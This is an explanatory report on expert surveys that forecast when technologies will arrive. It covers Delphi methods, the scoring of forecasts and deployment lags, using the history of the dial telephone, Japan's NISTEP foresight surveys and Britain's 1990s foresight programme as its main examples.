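# Expert surveys on when AI capabilities will arrive, and their record on technologies that spread slowly

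## What these surveys ask, and how a forecast date can be judged

An expert survey on technology collects forecasts from people who know a field and usually summarizes them as a single year, such as the year by which machines will translate speech or drive trucks. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, developed the practice in the 1950s and 1960s. Governments have since run such surveys across whole fields of science and engineering, and since 2016 researchers have put similar questions to people who work on artificial intelligence. Whether a forecast year proves right depends on which event the experts had in mind, and for most technologies several events could count as arrival.

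The automatic telephone exchange has at least five dates that could count as its arrival. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces its history. In early telephone systems, operators connected every call by hand at a switchboard. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889 and received a patent in 1891. A company bearing his name sold the equipment to small independent telephone firms, mostly for rural exchanges where they could not staff a switchboard around the clock. AT&T, by far the largest American telephone company, tried automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little money and worked no better than operators. Its first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dialing reached 32 percent of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The last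 exchange, on Santa Catalina Island off California, changed over on June 4, 1978.

An engineer asked in 1885 when machines would connect telephone calls could have answered 1889, the early 1890s, 1919, the 1930s or 1978, and had a case for each. Congressional hearings around 1940 raised the fear that telephone service would be completely mechanized within a few years, but that didn't happen until 1978.

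In this report, a technology is *feasible* once at least one well-resourced developer could build it if it chose to. It is *available* once others can obtain a working product or system. It is *first deployed* when somebody puts it to regular use for its real purpose, and *widely deployed* when such use reaches a stated scale, for example half of all telephones. The *deployment lag* is the time between availability and a stated level of use. For dial telephones, the lag from Strowger's first customers to half of AT&T's network was roughly four decades. A product can be available to one buyer before another. Strowger's switches were good enough for a village exchange years before AT&T's engineers thought them good enough for a large city.

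Much of the delay came from what had to change around the switch. Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who did not know a number. To do without them, AT&T had to change its handsets, directories, numbering and accounts, win regulators' approval for new prices, and teach the public to dial. Callers in big cities had always asked for an exchange by name, and a numeric dial could not transmit names until someone thought to print letters beside the digits. Even then, the machines paid for themselves only in large exchanges, and much of the population lived near small ones. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast this with hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics, which spread quickly because farmers and doctors had to change little else. A deployment lag therefore depends heavily on what else has to change around a task, and a panel of engineers may know no more about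 that than anyone else.

Surveys differ in whether they ask when a technology will be feasible or when it will be adopted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI researchers, has the clearest wording. It defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory would choose to. For its broadest questions, it added the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Other surveys, including Japan's, have asked for separate dates for feasibility and adoption. Many early surveys neither specified which they meant nor asked for both dates.

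### How a panel arrives at a date

RAND's best-known early exercise illustrates the method well, partly because its organizers were frank about its faults. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 35 were RAND staff. They divided them into six panels, on subjects from automation to the prevention of war, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, 14 or 15 people per panel replied to each questionnaire.

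The procedure was a *Delphi survey*. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, list four defining features. The experts answer anonymously and in more than one round. Between rounds, the organizers tell them what the group as a whole said, often with reasons from those who disagreed. At the end, the organizers take a statistical average of the final answers, and the experts don't have to agree. The design aims to pool knowledge as a committee does, without the pressure to side with the chairman or the best talker.

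Rowe and Wright recommend a Delphi panel of five to twenty experts with varied backgrounds, and about three rounds. According to *Delphi surveys*, a description of the method by the research institute IZT, members are chosen for their competence and willingness to take part, so the panel is not a sample of a profession. Grace and colleagues instead ran a single-round opinion survey of a field, collecting answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. Respondents had no chance to revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning.

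One item from the RAND study shows how far estimates can move between rounds. The science panel's median date for the popular use of drugs to control personality was 2050 in the first round of estimates, 2000 in the next and 1983 in the last. No development in pharmacology explained the 67-year shift, but Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item between rounds, first to specify non-narcotic drugs in widespread and socially accepted use, and later to exclude alcohol. They suspected that the more precise wording had narrowed the spread of answers, but could not say whether it had also moved the median.

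Gordon and Helmer also asked about different stages of a technology's life. They first asked the science panel to name needed breakthroughs that were "feasible" within fifty years, then asked for the probability of their "actual implementation". The final list includes both the feasibility of correcting hereditary defects, "not necessarily acceptance", and the widespread use of those drugs. Gordon and Helmer conceded that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that could only come gradually. Their population panel agreed far more closely on when birth control would be available than on how far people would accept it, an early hint that availability and acceptance are not equally hard to forecast.

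Surveys usually ask about timing in one of two ways. A *fixed-probabilities question* gives the respondent some probabilities, commonly 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asks by which year the event will have reached each. A *fixed-years question* asks how likely the event is within 10, 20 or 50 years. Gordon and Helmer used versions of both. Both forms ask for points on a single curve of rising probability, so their answers should agree. However, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), on the first of the recent surveys of AI researchers, reports that people do not answer the two forms as if they were equivalent.

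The organizers then have to combine the experts' answers into one date. The simplest way is to put every expert's 50 percent year in order and take the middle one, the *median forecast*. If five experts answer 2030, 2035, 2040, 2060 and never, the median is 2040. These answers have no mean, because "never" is not a number, which is a good practical reason to prefer medians when some experts doubt that the thing will happen at all. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a smooth probability curve to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50 percent. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that in a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, the combined date shifted somewhat with the method used.

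Experts' answers also vary widely around the median, and they tend to spread further on the late side. Gordon and Helmer measured the range that held the middle half of the answers for each event. On average, the range spanned about as many years as the median was away, and the median fell a third of the way through it. If the median was 2000, 36 years away, the middle half of the answers would typically run from 1988 to 2024. Individual experts' uncertainty was skewed in a similar way, with the year by which they were 90 percent confident about 1.8 times as far off as their 50 percent year.

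Rowe and Wright counted twelve studies in which Delphi groups did better than a plain average of separate opinions, two in which they did worse, and two with no real difference. This is decent support for Delphi as a way of pooling judgment, but thin support for using it to forecast decades ahead, because many of the experiments used students, and some had them guess almanac facts or college football scores. Rowe and Wright also cite earlier research that found expertise more useful for judging present conditions than for predicting change.

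### Scoring the forecast

Gordon and Helmer called their median the "break-even" date, meaning that the event is as likely to come after it as before. On that reading, one missed date is very weak evidence against a panel, because even a well-calibrated panel would miss about half of its dates.

A long list of dates is easier to judge than a single date, because about half the events should have happened by their forecast years if those are break-even dates. On twenty unrelated items, a panel with accurate medians would see five or fewer arrive on time in only about 2 percent of cases, so a score that low would be good reason to think its dates were too early. But items in the same survey are often related. A recession or a war can delay half the list, and one breakthrough can speed up a dozen items, so twenty forecasts from one survey provide less evidence than twenty independent tests.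 The count must also include items that never happened, and each item must be checked against the stage that the experts were asked to date. A forecast of 1920 for automatic telephone exchanges was 31 years late for the invention, almost exactly right for AT&T's first installation, and 58 years early for the end of the job.

Counting hits ignores how confident the forecasters were. For forecasts in the form of probabilities the usual measure is the *Brier score*, which Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form, for events that either happen or do not, it is

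Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means total confidence in the wrong outcome every time.

A forecaster gives probabilities that three events will happen by 2030. The first gets 90 percent and happens, so the penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The second gets 60 percent and does not happen, so the penalty is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The third gets 20 percent and does not happen, so the penalty is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. The score is the average penalty, about 0.137. Answering 50 percent to everything would have scored 0.25. Most of the penalty comes from the second forecast, even though 60 percent was not a bold claim.

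Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance and says so can expect a penalty of 0.21. Rounding up to certainty raises the expected penalty to 0.30. Brier wanted this because he had seen weather forecasters tempted to play the scoring system instead of reporting what they thought. He also compared a series of 85 forecasts with what happened. When the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but the probabilities they gave were too high.

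A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and a forecaster who couldn't tell which occasions were more likely to bring rain could have forecast a 30 percent chance every time. That would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, against about 0.095 for the actual forecasts. (Brier's original formula counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, which doubles every score.) When nearly all the events are rare, a forecaster can score well by calling everything unlikely.

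If a survey publishes only a median year, the Brier score cannot separate a good panel from a bad one. The median is a 50 percent forecast, which scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens by that year. Using the score requires the probabilities the experts gave for particular years, which a fixed-years question supplies directly. For the many older surveys that kept only medians, about the best anyone can do is count how many events happened by their median year.

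### From availability to use

A planner may want to know when a technology will be in wide use but have only a survey of when it will be available. Adding a typical deployment lag to the survey's median date tends to give too early an answer, and a made-up example shows why.

Say the technology is equally likely to become available in 2028, 2030 or 2036, and that wide use is equally likely to take a further 2, 6 or 20 years, whichever of those dates comes true. That makes nine equally likely outcomes:

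| Available in | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 6 years | Lag of 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | 2048 |
| 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2050 |
| 2036 | 2038 | 2042 | 2056 |

In order, the nine outcomes are 2030, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2042, 2048, 2050 and 2056, and their median is 2038. The median date of availability is 2030 and the median lag is 6 years, which add up to 2036. Only four of the nine outcomes fall in or before that year.

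The reason is that a slow step adds more time than a quick one removes. If availability slips to 2036, six years past its median, the shortest lag makes up only four of those years. If the lag is 20 years, fourteen more than its median, the earliest availability makes up only two. Five of the nine combinations include at least one slow step, and all five put wide use after 2036. With so few cases, the error is only two years. The larger danger for a planner is perhaps in the right-hand column, where wide use does not come until 2048 or later. That happens one time in three, and neither median reflects it.

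Unlike medians, means can safely be added. Here they add up to a date between 2040 and 2041, which is late because of the slow cases. The median also depends on the assumption that the two steps are independent. If late availability always went with a long lag, the only possible outcomes would be 2030, 2036 and 2056. The simple sum of the medians would then match the true median, 2036, but there would be a one-in-three chance of the actual date being twenty years later.

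So far "wide use" has been a single moment, which it never is. Adoption typically follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the last holdouts come round. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, trace the standard treatment to the economist Zvi Griliches, who in 1957 plotted the share of American corn land under hybrid seed. The usual formula is the logistic curve,

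share in use at time t = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where K is the eventual ceiling, b sets the speed and a fixes the position in time. Growth is fastest at half the ceiling, and the climb from 10 to 50 percent of the ceiling takes as long as the climb from 50 to 90. Two forecasters who agree about everything else can therefore give dates many years apart because one takes "widespread" to mean a tenth of users and the other nine tenths.

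A logistic curve fits the later years of the dial telephone's spread fairly well. Drawn through dial's 32 percent share in 1930 and 60 percent share in 1940, with a ceiling of 100 percent, the curve passes 99 percent in 1976, two years before Santa Catalina changed over. But it also puts about 12 percent of the network on dial in 1919, when AT&T had only just installed its first sets. The curve is much more useful once adoption is well under way than at the point when most surveys are taken. It also counts adopters without regard to how much they use the technology. A hospital that tries a tool on one ward counts the same as a hospital that uses it for every patient. Fink and colleagues cite research that found the S-shape fits poorly once intensity of use is included.

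Their own paper covers 31 technologies, from spinning spindles (1779) to 4G mobile networks (2009), in 139 countries. For each pairing of technology and country, they estimated an adoption lag by using the shape of the later growth in use to infer when the technology first arrived. Among the 1,275 pairings that gave usable estimates, the median lag was 36 years and the mean was 41. A tenth of the lags were 7 years or less, and a tenth were 81 years or more. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), an earlier study with the same general approach, found an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies.

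These figures support the long slow tail in the worked example, but they aren't suitable as direct inputs to it. They measure the time from a technology's invention to its first arrival in a country, whereas a deployment lag starts later, when the technology becomes available, and ends when its use reaches a stated level. Fink and colleagues also chose major technologies that eventually spread across rich and poor countries, which leaves out those that never did.

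Both studies found that newer technologies arrive faster. In the more recent one, the average lag falls from 51 years for the telephone to 14 for the personal computer, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G. Some of that speedup is real, though it is far from universal, since solar power took 56 years on average and electric cars 37. The limited period covered by the data also explains part of it, because 4G dates from 2009 and has not existed long enough to show a lag of forty years. Fink and colleagues also counted everyone within reach of a 4G signal, whether or not they owned a phone that could use it.

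## Japan's national technology surveys since 1971

Japan has the longest record for checking forecasts of this kind. Its government has run a Delphi survey of science and technology about every five years since 1971, each looking roughly thirty years ahead, and the organizers have also checked how the old forecasts turned out. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, calls Japan the only country with an unbroken series of such surveys. Yokoo worked on them at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), the government institute that has run them since the fifth survey in 1992.

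Experts in these surveys put dates on *topics*, each a one-sentence description of a future development. Each survey had two rounds, and the organizers took the median answer as the forecast year. The 1971 survey had 644 topics and drew 2,482 responses, and the 1992 survey had 1,149 topics and 2,385 responses. One topic from 1971 was a worldwide network for booking transport and hotel rooms, which the experts expected in 1980. Another was a nationwide emergency medical network that would get patients quickly to the right hospital, expected in 1986. The Japanese reports call a topic *realized* when it has come true.

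Until 2005, the wording of a topic also indicated which stage its single date referred to. Topics ended in one of four standard expressions, meaning that scientists would explain something, somebody would develop it, it would come into practical use, or it would spread widely. Practical use corresponds roughly to first deployment and widespread use to wide deployment, although the published examples seldom give a number of users. The Institute for Future Technology, a Japanese research institute, sorted the topics by stage in its *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey*. Topics about widespread use made up 19 percent of the 1971 survey, 31 percent of the 1982 survey and 27 percent of the 1992 survey.

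### What had come true after twenty years

NISTEP has panels of experts judge each survey about twenty years after it was taken. For the round of judging at the end of 2009, it used the twelve panels that were already working on the ninth survey. They marked every old topic as fully realized, partly realized or not realized. The Institute for Future Technology gives these results for the first five surveys:

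| Survey | Judged in | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 2009 panels also reassessed the four older surveys. Yokoo reports that around 70 percent of topics across all five surveys had been at least partly realized. Older surveys have a larger share of fully realized topics, but the unrealized share stays at about 30 percent. To Yokoo, this suggests that those topics were out of reach for decades or were no longer worth pursuing.

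The *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022), a later review that NISTEP commissioned from the Institute for Future Technology, reached the same figure. It examined 1,596 topics from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys and found that about 70 percent had come true at least in part. The institute's staff first searched press releases and news articles for evidence. They then asked NISTEP's network of experts about the doubtful cases in an online questionnaire, and people with experience of earlier surveys made the final decisions.

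The two figures of 70 percent don't measure quite the same thing. The later review covered 1,065 topics from the seventh survey (2001), 384 that had appeared only in the sixth (1997), and 147 from the fifth that earlier judges had marked as not realized. Including the fifth survey's failures but not its successes lowers the later review's rate.

Neither figure measures whether the experts got the years right. Yokoo states that the assessors did not compare forecast years with actual ones, because it is often hard to determine the year in which something was realized. They judged only whether each topic had been realized as of 2009. If two panels each forecast ten inventions for 1985, and one panel's inventions all arrived in 1985 while the other's all arrived in 2005, an assessor in 2009 would give both panels 100 percent. The hotel booking network in the 1971 survey, for example, came true,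 but the assessment does not record whether it did so in 1980 or many years later.

The 20-year results also include topics that were not yet due. In the life science part of the 1992 survey, for example, nearly half of the topics had forecast years after 2010, so none of these could count as late in 2009, even if the forecast was poor.

About three quarters of the topics counted as realized were only partly realized. Weighting each survey in the table by its number of topics gives about 18 percent fully realized and 53 percent partly realized. Assessors could use "partly" when some of a topic's contents had come true, or when it had come true from some viewpoints but not others. In the 2022 review, they could also use it when a topic's definition was unclear but something like it had happened.

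The assessors did not apply a strict test in 2009 when they judged whether forecasts had partly come true. Yokoo's list of forecasts realized more than five years early includes thirteen topics from the 1992 survey, all of which the assessors had marked as partly realized. Among them are space tourism around the Earth, forecast for 2016; artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, forecast for 2017; and human efforts helping to bring the Earth's heat budget into balance, forecast for 2016.

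The 1992 survey's dates look about right or even cautious on a lenient count of which topics came true, but much too early on a strict count. If each median was a date by which the topic had an even chance of coming true, somewhat more than half of the topics due by 2009 should have come true by then, since many had been due a few years earlier. On the lenient count, 68 percent of all the survey's topics, including those not yet due, had come true. On the strict count, which includes only fully realized topics, 10 percent had. Even if just half of the topics were due by 2009, and every fully realized topic was among them, only one due topic in five had fully come true.

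NISTEP has not always discouraged the more flattering interpretation. Its English summary of the ninth survey, *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010), presents the 70 percent in an appendix under the title "Reliability of experts' perspectives", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that seven dates in ten were correct.

Full realization fell from 28 to 10 percent at least partly because the topics changed, so the fall is not clear evidence that Japanese experts got worse at forecasting. The Institute for Future Technology classed 24 percent of the 1971 topics as short-term forecasts, against under 2 percent of the 1992 topics, and Yokoo found that topics with early forecast years were more likely to have come true. Later surveys also had more topics about basic scientific explanation and about widespread use. These changes can't explain the whole fall,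 because the 1977 survey had a larger share of short-term topics than the 1971 survey and still had fewer full successes. Different people also judged each survey, and the percentages don't show whether the judges of 2009 were stricter than those of 1989.

### Which topics failed, and why

The assessors had particular trouble with topics about widespread use. The Institute for Future Technology explains that whether such a topic has come true depends on conditions in society as well as on the technology, so the assessors often chose "partly". A system that once counted as complete can also become inadequate as the population and its needs change. In emergency medicine, experts in 1971 forecast a nationwide network for 1986. The topic appeared again in 1977 with a forecast of 1990, and a similar system appeared in 1982 with a forecast of 1997. Yokoo counts most of these topics as realized,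 yet experts in the ninth survey expected a flexible regional system for emergency care to arrive in 2021.

Medicine, life science and the environment had relatively high rates of realization when partial successes were counted. Information and communications did well on full realization but less well on this broader measure. Transport and energy had low rates. NISTEP suggests that large, centrally planned systems need frequent revision, and that bigger plans need more.

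In transport, the expected date for urban traffic control kept getting later. In 1971 the experts expected a comprehensive system to keep traffic flowing smoothly in major cities by 1983. The 1977 survey moved the date to 1996, and later surveys gave 1997, 1998 and 2003 for similar systems. The assessors counted only the 1982 version as a partial success. By the ninth survey, the surveys had split the single system into smaller topics, such as linking traffic signals to engine control and using automated driving to make more efficient use of expressways.

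When the assessors marked a topic as not realized, they also recorded why. The most common reason was generally technical problems, not slow adoption. In medicine and health care, technical problems accounted for more than 75 percent of failures in all five surveys. Cost mattered more in energy, transport, construction, space and marine technology, and was sometimes the leading reason there. The assessors cited social problems and lack of need more often for the 1971 and 1977 surveys, which had many topics about social matters. The share of failures attributed to technical problems grew with each later survey.

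Yokoo lists thirteen unrealized topics from among the hundred most important that the 1992 survey had forecast for 2009 or earlier. The assessors blamed technical difficulty alone for seven, including an HIV vaccine, forecast for 2003, and the extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors, forecast for 2008. For an eighth, a rise in average five-year cancer survival above 70 percent, they blamed a combination of technical, social and cost problems. They attributed only two to purely social reasons. Slow adoption cannot explain the missed HIV vaccine forecast, since there was no vaccine to adopt.

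In communications and electronics, forecast technologies often failed to arrive because a different technology did the same job. Respondents to the 1992 survey expected that by 2004 an international ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone network, would connect Japan automatically with almost every country. By 2009 the assessors had marked the topic as overtaken by an alternative. People did get worldwide digital connections, but through the internet rather than the ISDN network named in the topic. The 1971 topic on a booking network fared better because it described what the network would do without specifying how it would work.

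The assessors gave reasons only for topics they marked as not realized, which is less than a third of the total. A technology that works but has reached only a few users would usually be marked as partly realized, and the assessors gave no reasons for those topics. Slow adoption could therefore still explain much of the partial success, even though technical difficulty was the main cause of outright failure.

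Experts also made forecasts that were too late, especially in life science. The 1992 survey forecast that 46 life science topics would be realized after 2010, but assessors in 2009 judged that 29 of them had already been fully or partly realized. In energy and space, only one or two topics had been realized early. The best-known miss came shortly before February 1997, when experts in the sixth survey forecast that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. That February, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned this way.

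Yokoo blames the use of medians, which can hide the views of the few people who foresee a breakthrough. Yokoo and Koshiba (2016), in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, give another example from a survey taken a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986. Some comments in the survey suggested that they might come early, but the combined result did not reflect this. It is hard to know how much weight to give this example, since a minority that expects early breakthroughs will also expect many that never come.

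### Nuclear waste and error-free software

The 1992 survey forecast two developments for 2009 that had not happened by the end of that year, for different reasons. One was the practical use of a technology for disposing of solidified high-level nuclear waste. The other was the ability to develop large software quickly and without errors, through advances in verification.

For nuclear waste, the assessors gave a social problem as the only reason. They did not specify the problem, but it was most likely the difficulty of finding a community willing to have the waste buried nearby. Engineers could have correctly predicted every technical step and still have missed the date, because practical use also required somebody to agree to a site. Surveying more engineers would have done little to help predict when that would happen.

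NISTEP's *S&T Foresight 2019* (2019), the summary of the eleventh survey, includes a method of greatly reducing the volume of high-level nuclear waste by using particle accelerators to turn its radioactive elements into others. The experts expected its technical realization in 2041, among the latest dates for the survey's 702 topics.

For error-free software, the assessors gave technical difficulty as the reason. The Institute for Future Technology later used this topic as an example of how its 2022 review sorted forecasts into categories. Programmers usually look for errors by running a program on test cases, which can miss errors that the tests do not cover. Formal verification is stricter because it uses a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, to show that the program has some stated property for every input that the proof covers. The method worked long before it was practical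 for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years of expert work.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project by Anthropic, an American AI company, and its partner Theorem. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. One proof concerns a library for RISC-V, an open design for computer chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

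This goes a long way towards fulfilling the 1992 forecast, seventeen years after the predicted year. The topic specified both speed and freedom from errors. The proofs remove much of the expert labor that made verification slow, but they match the second requirement less well. A program can be free of memory errors and still give the wrong answer, and the RISC-V proof covers only one thread and inputs up to a maximum size. Libraries are also components of large systems, not large systems themselves. Under the Japanese rules the topic would now surely count as partly realized, though a strict judge would still call it unrealized.

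The assessors were probably right in 2009 to call the obstacle technical, although they could equally well have listed a method that takes 20 person-years under cost. The ability to produce proofs is what changed, and there is no sign that programmers had simply been reluctant to use them. The 1992 experts only had to estimate when such development would become possible. They did not have to predict its deployment, meaning how much of the world's software would come with proofs, and when.

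### Asking for two dates

In the eighth survey, NISTEP began to ask these two questions separately, requesting two dates for each of its 858 topics. NISTEP's *Science and Technology Foresight Survey Delphi Analysis* (2005) defines the first, technological realization, as the completion of "a technological environment enabling the desired function". The second, social application, is when the technology "becomes possible to utilize in products, services, etc." With two dates, the wording of a topic no longer had to name a stage. The seventh survey's "practical application of effective measures to prevent cancer metastasis" became "effective technology to prevent cancer metastasis".

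The Japanese surveys have included the prevention of metastasis, the spread of a cancer to other parts of the body, since 1977. The 1982, 1987 and 1992 surveys listed the topic under both life science and medicine, so each produced two forecasts for the same event. The ninth survey, published in 2010, also gives two dates, but for a different, newer reason.

| Survey | Forecast year | Years ahead |
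|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |
| 2010 | 2023 (technique established), 2032 (general clinical use) | 13 and 22 |

The forecast stayed between about 13 and 22 years away for more than three decades, which suggests that the experts did not know when the problem would be solved and kept choosing a comfortably distant date. The nine-year gap in the ninth survey between a working drug and general treatment at least helps planners see that these are different events. But in the earlier surveys, asking about the same event under a different field moved the date by three or four years, so a gap of a few years between two dates may not mean much.

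The nine-year gap is also approximate. Experts in the ninth survey chose from periods such as 2021–2030 and 2031–2040, so the years 2023 and 2032 must be estimates of where the median fell within a ten-year period. The gap was similar for cheap, large thin-film solar cells with at least 20 percent efficiency, for which experts in that survey expected the technology in 2019 and general use in 2027.

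NISTEP has changed what the two dates mean. In the eighth survey, both referred to the first country to reach each stage, unless a topic specified otherwise. In the ninth, the technical date was when a technology would become possible somewhere in the world, and the social date was when people in Japan would apply it or it would spread there. In the tenth survey, taken in 2014, the technical date could be when a technology's prospects became clear in the laboratory. The social date could be when a product or service became available or when it became widespread, and it covered use in Japan or Japanese-led use abroad.

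The gap between the two dates therefore only roughly measures deployment lag. It can begin before the technology is available to anyone, and it can end with either the first product on sale or general use, so two experts could give the same second date while imagining very different numbers of users. The gap also includes the time a foreign invention takes to reach Japan.

The tenth survey covered 932 topics, and the most common first-round gap between the technical and social dates was five years. That looks short beside the dial telephone's four decades, but experts' preference for round numbers may explain much of it. They could choose any year from 2015 to 2050, but the first-round median for the technical date was exactly 2020 or 2025 for 607 of the 931 topics for which Yokoo and Koshiba compared the two rounds. The median for the social date was exactly 2025 for 401 topics. Experts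 who answer in round years will give a gap of five or ten years even if they have thought little about how the technology will spread.

In the second round, individual answers moved further toward a gap of five years. Some experts who had first given gaps of zero or ten years changed to five, while those who had started with five mostly stayed there. The share of topics with a gap of exactly five years still fell slightly, because medians can move in ways that individual answers do not. The experts also became a little more cautious, with forecasts for roughly a fifth of the topics moving later, typically by two or three years. Answers about use in society changed more than answers about technical success. On average, about six in ten of the experts answering on a topic rated their own knowledge of it as low. European surveys in the 1990s examined whether deeper expertise improves such forecasts.

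The eleventh survey, in 2019, allows a better overall comparison of the two sets of dates. After two rounds, NISTEP had answers from 5,352 experts on 702 topics. They expected 76 percent of the topics to be technically realized by 2030 and 97 percent by 2035. They expected 39 percent to be in use in society by 2030 and 87 percent by 2035. If the share in use rises steadily between those two years, it reaches 76 percent in about 2034, about four years after the technical share does. This is a rough measure of the gap between two totals, and the gaps for individual topics could be much longer. The NISTEP slides on the questionnaire show that experts again chose from bands of years, this time mostly five years wide.

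Health, energy and materials had many topics with late technical dates, but the NISTEP summary does not give a typical gap for each field. It places AI in a field of 107 topics on information technology, analytics and services, and lists the areas of that field where the experts expected delays. Tools for designing policies and institutions were late on both dates. Computer systems, business applications, human-machine interaction and "social implementation" were late only in use. Data science and AI was on neither list. This is only weak evidence that the experts expected AI to spread quickly, because a topic about using AI in a company might have been filed under business applications.

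The same experts did see obstacles outside the laboratory. For 27 of the 107 topics, more than half of the experts said the government needed to work on laws and regulations, among other things. That was far more topics than in any other field. They also rated Japan's international competitiveness lower in this field than in the other six. This matters for the second date, which depends on when people in Japan use a technology, wherever it was invented.

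More than 4,700 experts answered the twelfth survey (Koiwai, 2026), and NISTEP added the data to its collection in 2025, according to two of its researchers (Kishimoto and Tomizawa, 2025). Koiwai's article covers which topics the experts thought most important, and better reuse of materials in battery production ranked first. This focus on importance fits the purpose of the surveys, which NISTEP's *Overview of the 12th Science and Technology Foresight* (2024) describes as evidence for the government's science plans and a reference for setting research goals. A ministry deciding what to fund can use a ranking by importance even if the predicted dates are wrong, which may be one reason nobody has put much effort into checking the dates.

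Nobody appears to have scored the second dates, the ones for use in society. NISTEP has assessed old topics with every survey since 1992 (Kishimoto, Yokoo and Tomizawa, 2015), but it usually waits about twenty years. The 2022 review ends with the seventh survey, the last with a single date per topic. The eighth survey reached its twentieth year in 2025, so its pairs of dates are now old enough to assess by NISTEP's custom. An assessor would first have to decide how many users count as use in society, since none of NISTEP's definitions gives a number, and then record whether each event happened and in what year.

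## European technology surveys of the 1990s and the optimism of specialists

In European surveys of the 1990s, the people who claimed to know the most about a topic were also the most optimistic about it. This gives some reason to doubt that a panel of specialists would predict dates better than the respondents to Japan's tenth survey, many of whom said they knew little about the topics.

Delphi surveys were coming back into use in Europe in the 1990s. According to Cuhls and colleagues, they had fallen out of use outside Japan after the early studies. Kreling (1977), in *Should we trust the oracle?*, asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast how their predictions had fared. The forecasts had been too optimistic, and many of the contributors had lost faith in the method.

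The admission deserves some weight because forecasters usually have reason to defend their old predictions. But only about eight years had passed, which was enough time to test only the nearest dates. Contributors who already regretted taking part may also have judged their forecasts more harshly than an outsider would.

### Britain's forecasts a decade later

Britain launched its Technology Foresight Programme in 1994, with fifteen expert panels and a Delphi survey, to tie public spending on science and technology more closely to wealth creation. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which reviewed the programme for the Parliament elected in 1997, called it a flagship of the previous government's science policy.

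In *The UK technology foresight programme*, Brandes (2009) checked the survey statements from three of the programme's fifteen panels. On average, the experts had expected two thirds of the statements to come true by 2004, but only a fraction had done so by 2006.

Expecting two thirds of the list to have come true would be too strict if the dates were medians. An accurate panel could then expect as few as half of the statements due by 2004, or a third of the whole list, to have come true on time. The check in 2006 also allowed two extra years, enough to include statements that narrowly missed their dates. Three panels are a small sample, and the British result may depend on which ones Brandes picked, since in Japan forecasts about transport and energy fared worse than those about medicine.

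Brandes tested three explanations: the experts were too optimistic, they gave answers that might attract funding, or the statements were badly written.

Optimism in this sense is an honest mistake, whereas *strategic answering* means choosing an answer for its effect on the survey's readers, whether or not one believes it. The British experts had a motive to do this because the programme was meant to steer public money, but that motive doesn't clearly favor early dates. A technology that will arrive in three years anyway hardly needs a grant, and one that is thirty years away looks like a poor investment. An expert who wanted funds would do best to name a date in between and rate the technology as very important. One person's answer barely moves the median, but the median will move if everyone in a small field has the same interest.

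Bad wording can make a reasonable forecast look wrong. Suppose experts are asked when most shops will use packaging that is fully recyclable and costs no more than plastic. If each of these three conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met by 2004, independently of the others, the chance that all three are met is only 51 percent. An expert who thinks mainly about the new packaging itself will give too early a date for all three. A strict assessor will then mark the forecast wrong, even if the packaging arrived on time.

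The British panels worked under conditions that make careless statements more likely. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, praised the programme's openness but complained that timetables were exceptionally tight and that panels were poorly briefed on their purpose. It also found that panels felt pressure to reach conclusions before anyone had fully analyzed the data.

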